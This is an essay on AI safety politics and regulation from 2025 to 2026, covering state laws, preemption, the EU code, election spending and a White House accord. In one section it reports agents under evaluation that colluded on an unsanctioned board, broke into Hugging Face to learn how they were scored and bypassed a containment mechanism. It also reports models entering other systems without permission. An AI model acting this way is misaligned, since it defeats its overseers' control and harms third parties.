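New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 than the one that became law. The June version applied to developers that spent over $100 million on training and required them to prevent "critical harm", according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* (2025). In December, Transformer reported that Hochul wanted to replace the entire text with SB 53's wording. She signed the act on 19 December after legislators promised to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The maximum fines fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, the threshold for the heavier duties changed from computing to revenue, and enforcement moved to January 2027.

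New York departed from the copy of SB 53 that Hochul sought by keeping a much shorter deadline for incident reports and creating an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with the office, name their major owners and pay its running costs. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without registering. The office can also write further reporting and publication rules without new legislation, a power that no California agency has under SB 53.

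SB 53 is probably the best evidence so far that advocates can get a rule adopted. An official analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sources. Encode, under its earlier name, had also sponsored SB 1047. The panel Newsom appointed after his veto helped the advocates, and the Legislature endorsed the panel's principles in the statute. It also helped that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as the Legislature noted.

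Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

### Preemption after the moratorium

Republicans tried again within months to override state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) described them seeking support in Congress for the language in November. By 3 December, the second attempt had also failed.

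Trump then tried to act without Congress. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so on 11 December he signed one directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* (2026) describes the resulting AI Litigation Task Force, which targets state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws on AI development. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) identifies the California and New York laws as possible prime targets for a federal challenge.

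On 24 April, the Justice Department made Colorado its first target by joining xAI's suit against the state's law on algorithmic discrimination. This was the only state law Trump's order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law itself compels discrimination and so violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). That argument would be hard to make against a law about catastrophic risk.

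Some of xAI's other claims would transfer more easily to SB 53. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists compelled speech and interference with interstate commerce among them, and SB 53 compels companies to publish documents and applies to developers outside California. xAI's separate suit against AB 2013, a California law that makes companies disclose information about their training data, may be a closer test. A district court refused to suspend AB 2013, and xAI had appealed by the time of the Colorado case.

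The moratorium had offered the states nothing in return for their powers. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but would also set some federal rules on catastrophic risk. This was close to the narrow moratorium that Hashim had expected to pass. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. One safety group complained to Roll Call, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

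The sponsors came back on 23 July with the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require published model documentation, risk-management frameworks, incident reports, assessments of catastrophic risk and independent audits, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers. Obernolte had opposed frontier licences in 2024. He was now sponsoring the audits that California had dropped to get Newsom's signature, though as part of a national standard meant to prevent a patchwork of state laws.

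By September, Senate negotiators were discussing an even stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report on talks between Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under the draft, developers would be required to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

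Cruz had led the campaign for the moratorium and attacked Biden's much milder order, so his part in these talks is a striking change. But advocates may not have persuaded him. Supporters of preemption had learned from repeated defeats that they would have to offer something in exchange, and advocates had helped bring about at least the first of these.

### The European Union's code

Europe's rules carry heavier penalties. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, qualifies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) warned that such disagreements over scope and definitions look small but have often held up legislation.

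The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to meet the act's duties. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer must assess each such model for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The developer must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and report its findings to the European Commission's AI Office when it brings the model to market. It must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and report serious incidents within deadlines of two to fifteen days. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, was among the independent experts who chaired the drafting, which gave the movement a direct way to get its ideas into the text.

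OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance with the act in some other way.

In the summer of 2025 the chief executives of ASML and Airbus joined other business leaders in asking for a two-year pause to the EU AI Act, and a Commission spokesperson answered that "there is no stop on the clock", as Transformer reported. In November the Commission nevertheless proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Its amendments would not change the timetable for frontier models, under which the Commission could enforce developers' duties from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales,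 compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

### Are transparency rules worth winning?

A sceptic can fairly object that the American laws make companies write documents they were mostly writing already. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act prescribes particular tests, as Gluck pointed out, so it is unclear how much testing a developer must do. Officials cannot block the release of a model that looks dangerous. The fines are trivial for the companies that would pay them, and private parties cannot sue under New York's law.

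Supporters reply that the frameworks now bind the companies that write them. California's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework, and the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, called mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

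Supporters also argue that later laws can add to these, and there is already some evidence for that. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Caleb Knapp of the advocacy group Secure AI Now described the FRONTIER Act as building on work in California, New York and Illinois, and called it "the strongest federal frontier bill to date". Hochul suggested in September 2026 that New York could also require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), which would revive the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. But the federal bills would replace the state laws they build on, so a weak compromise in Congress could leave the movement with less than it has now.

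There has been little time to see whether the state laws work. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026. It opened registration on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. A week after registration opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). California's emergency services office will begin publishing annual reports on safety incidents in 2027.

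## Did the incidents and elections of 2026 restore the movement's influence?

In July 2026, two months before New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mostly to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation. OpenAI now had to explain an automated cyberattack and models that had evaded human control, both of which Biden's order had described as things a future system might do.

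Anthropic then reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta reported a testing incident of its own (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, which brought a surge of public attention (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. Anton Leicht had argued in 2025 that advocates had nothing to replace their old advantage as the people who could explain AI to politicians. The incidents gave them a replacement, because nobody needed an expert to see why a break-in was bad.

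### How the AI companies' positions split

In 2023 Sam Altman urged the Senate to require licences for powerful AI models, and he and Dario Amodei signed the same statement on the risk of extinction from AI. By 2026 money linked to their companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, was funding opposite sides of the American fight over AI regulation.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and the next year its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of its main donors. The company was still open to some federal rules, and on 2 June 2026 it published a proposal for Congress, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*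 calls for decisions about frontier AI to go through "democratic processes". It also lists voluntary White House commitments and developers' work with CAISI, the federal testing centre, among the existing building blocks of a safety framework.

Anthropic took the opposite approach and lost favor in Washington. By September, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei had become a "MAGA bogeyman" and the industry's most prominent advocate of slower frontier development, though he still had a seat at the White House table that month. Anthropic is also not a disinterested ally of the safety movement. Its leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Advocates disagree about how to treat such a company. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN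 #85*, described a dispute between those who want developers to stop advancing AI's capabilities and those who would rather keep the most responsible developers in the lead.

On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed to limit the pace of AI development. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards.

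These proposals are closer to the 2023 pause letter than anything the companies had offered before, but they are small or conditional. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. OpenAI's limits depend on its rivals agreeing to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, was harsher about what would come after any slowdown, which he summarized as "The Plan is No Plan." He thinks most AI companies know that the public does not want AI systems put in charge of the world, but have no better idea of what to do once such systems exist.

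### Two sides with money

Leading the Future had looked formidable when it launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Brockman. Its donors wanted a single federal law to override the states' rules, and the group aimed to make supporting AI regulation politically damaging. It was opposed by Public First, a safety group backed by Anthropic, and two newer committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together.

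Published counts of the spending differ, partly because people sort the groups differently. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, used federal election filings that Transformer's tracker had collected by 6 November. On that count AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the election:

- $27.9 million came from what Gage calls the Tech Right, chiefly Leading the Future and its affiliates.
- $44.4 million came from AI safety and "AI populist" groups together.

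Advocates' side therefore outspent the industry's by about 1.6 to 1. That would have been hard to imagine in 2025, when the Center for AI Policy ran out of money and closed. But the advocates' $44.4 million combines the spending of two factions, safety groups and populists who oppose big technology companies generally. Gage counts Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance as populist, while *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) calls both safety groups. The safety movement's own share of the total depends on which label is right.

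Leading the Future caused some of its own troubles. Hashim and Irwin reported that it received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Conway's spokesman, Jay Carney, said Conway regretted giving it money. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave money to its opponents. The group still had more than $20 million in mid-October, so a lack of money does not explain its caution.

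It had also begun to choose easier races. Most of the roughly $4.65 million in its latest disclosures went to contests that were not close. It even spent $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) also found that the industry's committees were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties.

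### Alex Bores loses, and his opponent backs regulation

The best test of what this money could do was the primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, which was more than a quarter of everything it had spent by mid-October. Supporters of regulation spent heavily on his behalf, but he lost to Micah Lasher.

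The campaign succeeded in keeping one legislator out of Congress, though too many factors affect a primary for anyone to say that the advertisements decided it. It failed as a warning to others. A super PAC of this kind does not need to defeat every opponent if one defeat persuades the rest to keep quiet, but Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

This should not reassure safety groups much. They could not win the race for the candidate who wrote one of their most important laws, though they had every reason to try. Lasher's position is better evidence of what Democratic voters in Manhattan wanted to hear than of the power of either side's money.

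### The November results

Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, called the midterms the first test of how voters felt about the AI race. On their face, the results were excellent for advocates. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, won his race for Congress in San Francisco, weeks after Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting him. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported the defeat of Darline Graham, whom Leading the Future's network had supported. Public First celebrated "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Politico's post-election report named the "AI doomers" the year's winners.

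But Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including most of those Public First supported. Since Republicans lost with the safety movement's money as well as with the industry's, their party probably mattered more than their position on AI.

The populists' perfect record is less impressive for the same reason. If each of the 11 targets had a 50% chance of losing, the chance of all of them losing would have been about 1 in 2,000. If each had an 80% chance of losing, it would have been about 1 in 12, and higher in practice, because close races tend to go the same way when one party does well. Tomorrow Together was a Democratic group attacking Republicans in close races in a good year for Democrats. A proper test would compare its races with similar ones in which no AI group spent money.

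Wiener's win is harder to attribute to the national mood, since San Francisco elects Democrats even in bad years for the party. It is also hard to attribute to AI, since he was an established state senator with a long record on other subjects. The result does show that sponsoring the country's most contested AI bill did not end his career, and it gives Congress a member who has already negotiated a frontier safety law with the companies it covers.

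In the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks called the election results a success for advocates of regulation but thought it "unclear how strongly AI impacted the results" in congressional races. Their caution is more credible because the Center had a clear interest in presenting the election as a victory for its side.

### What were voters angry about?

Polls from the campaign seem to contradict each other because their questions differed. A few days before the vote, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cited a New York Times/Siena survey in which almost nobody named AI as their top issue. An NBC exit poll, reported by Gage, found that most voters gave AI real weight. The 2024 poll on SB 1047 measured opinion on a specific bill.

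| Poll | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | Californians | Whether they favoured SB 1047 | 62% for, 25% against |
| New York Times/Siena, October 2026 | Voters, before the election | The most important issue in deciding their vote, with a free choice of answer | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | People who had voted | How much AI and data centres mattered to their vote | 56% called them a crucial or major factor |

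Both 2026 figures can be true because the questions differed. The first allowed one answer, and people will usually choose the price of food over AI. The second let people call any number of things important, and, as Hiscott and Hendrycks pointed out, more of them chose government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than AI. Leicht saw broad support with low priority in 2025. The exit poll suggests that the priority has risen, but nobody can say by how much without an earlier poll using the same question.

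A bigger problem for the safety movement is that the exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, so a voter who fears extinction and a voter who fears a higher electricity bill gave the same answer. The ballot measures separate these concerns better, since they dealt with data centres rather than with what a trained model can do. Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures and went against the industry in 40. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban on data centres into its city charter. Voters in Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating conditions on large computing companies that seek tax breaks.

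*A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) describes the vote as a revolt against data centres and "tech oligarchs", and cites an analysis that found Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also treats opposition to data centres as central. Harm to children was a separate source of pressure. Hashim and Irwin reported that the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that its chatbot hurts children, and modelled their case on an earlier one against Meta.

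Catastrophic risk did enter the campaign. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, proposed banning superintelligent AI and AI that improves itself without human help, and called the matter "the existential crisis of our time". A major party's Senate nominee would have been unlikely to say this in 2023. Still, most of the anger voters expressed in the election was about data centers, electricity bills and wealthy men, and safety advocates were using that anger to support their own cause.

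Safety advocates had allied with other groups before, in the coalition that defeated the moratorium in 2025. Leicht's warning about allying with opponents of data centres now applies to a much larger group of possible allies. A town's ban on a data centre may slow AI development slightly or just move construction to the next county, but it doesn't make developers test their models.

### The accord on "Super Intelligence"

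The most important access in the summer of 2026 was to the White House, and companies had more of it than advocates did. The White House had started talking to the companies before the election campaign reached its height. On 1 June it issued an executive order on promoting advanced AI "innovation and security". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in early August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion over how Washington would regulate frontier models. Smaller laboratories complained about the secrecy.

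On 29 September Trump and the heads of the industry signed what he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Amodei, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The text, most of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), fills about a page. Each company undertakes to put in place four layers of control:

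1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

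Two items in this list would have pleased the movement in any earlier year. The word "alignment", once a specialist term, now appears in a document Trump signed. The third layer also covers outside audits, which Wiener gave up to get SB 53 signed.

But the auditors report to the company's own board. The text sets no level of danger at which a company must stop training or hold back a model, and gives the government no right to see the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to Mascellino, the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that several of the practices were already in place, and they do not always work. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed an internal mechanism that OpenAI had built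 to keep it off the web.

The accord has about as much legal force as Biden's voluntary commitments of July 2023. Biden followed those commitments with an order that imposed reporting duties. Trump signed an order on the same day as the accord, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes its purpose as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order left the existing legal definition in place for the time being and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one to Congress.

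Even so, the accord was a large change from early 2025, when Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The incidents probably did more than lobbying to bring it about. Basu described the accord as Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far, and the first layer's language about hacking closely matches those failures. The companies also had their own reasons to sign, since a voluntary pact might hold off a law. David Sacks treated the accord as settling the matter, while Amodei called it "a start".

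### The Force and the pending bills

A few days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. According to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026), their first task is to keep America ahead in AI, but Trump also told them to deal with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies. That instruction gives advocates a formal channel to the group.

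The Force's first meeting, in October, encouraged safety advocates more than its name had. The Force commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and assigned Michael to set up ways to report incidents. Safety advocates had been pressing these subjects since 2023. It is unclear whether companies will have to report anything, because a task force cannot create a legal duty by itself.

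Only Congress can impose binding duties on frontier developers nationwide, and by early December it had not. The AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act and the Senate negotiators' draft were still pending. The existing binding duties came from state and European law, though the courts could add more. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

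The accord's signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Democrats will control House committees from January, and Representative Greg Casar promised before the election that they would make AI executives testify if they won the House. A committee chair can call a hearing, but a law would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.
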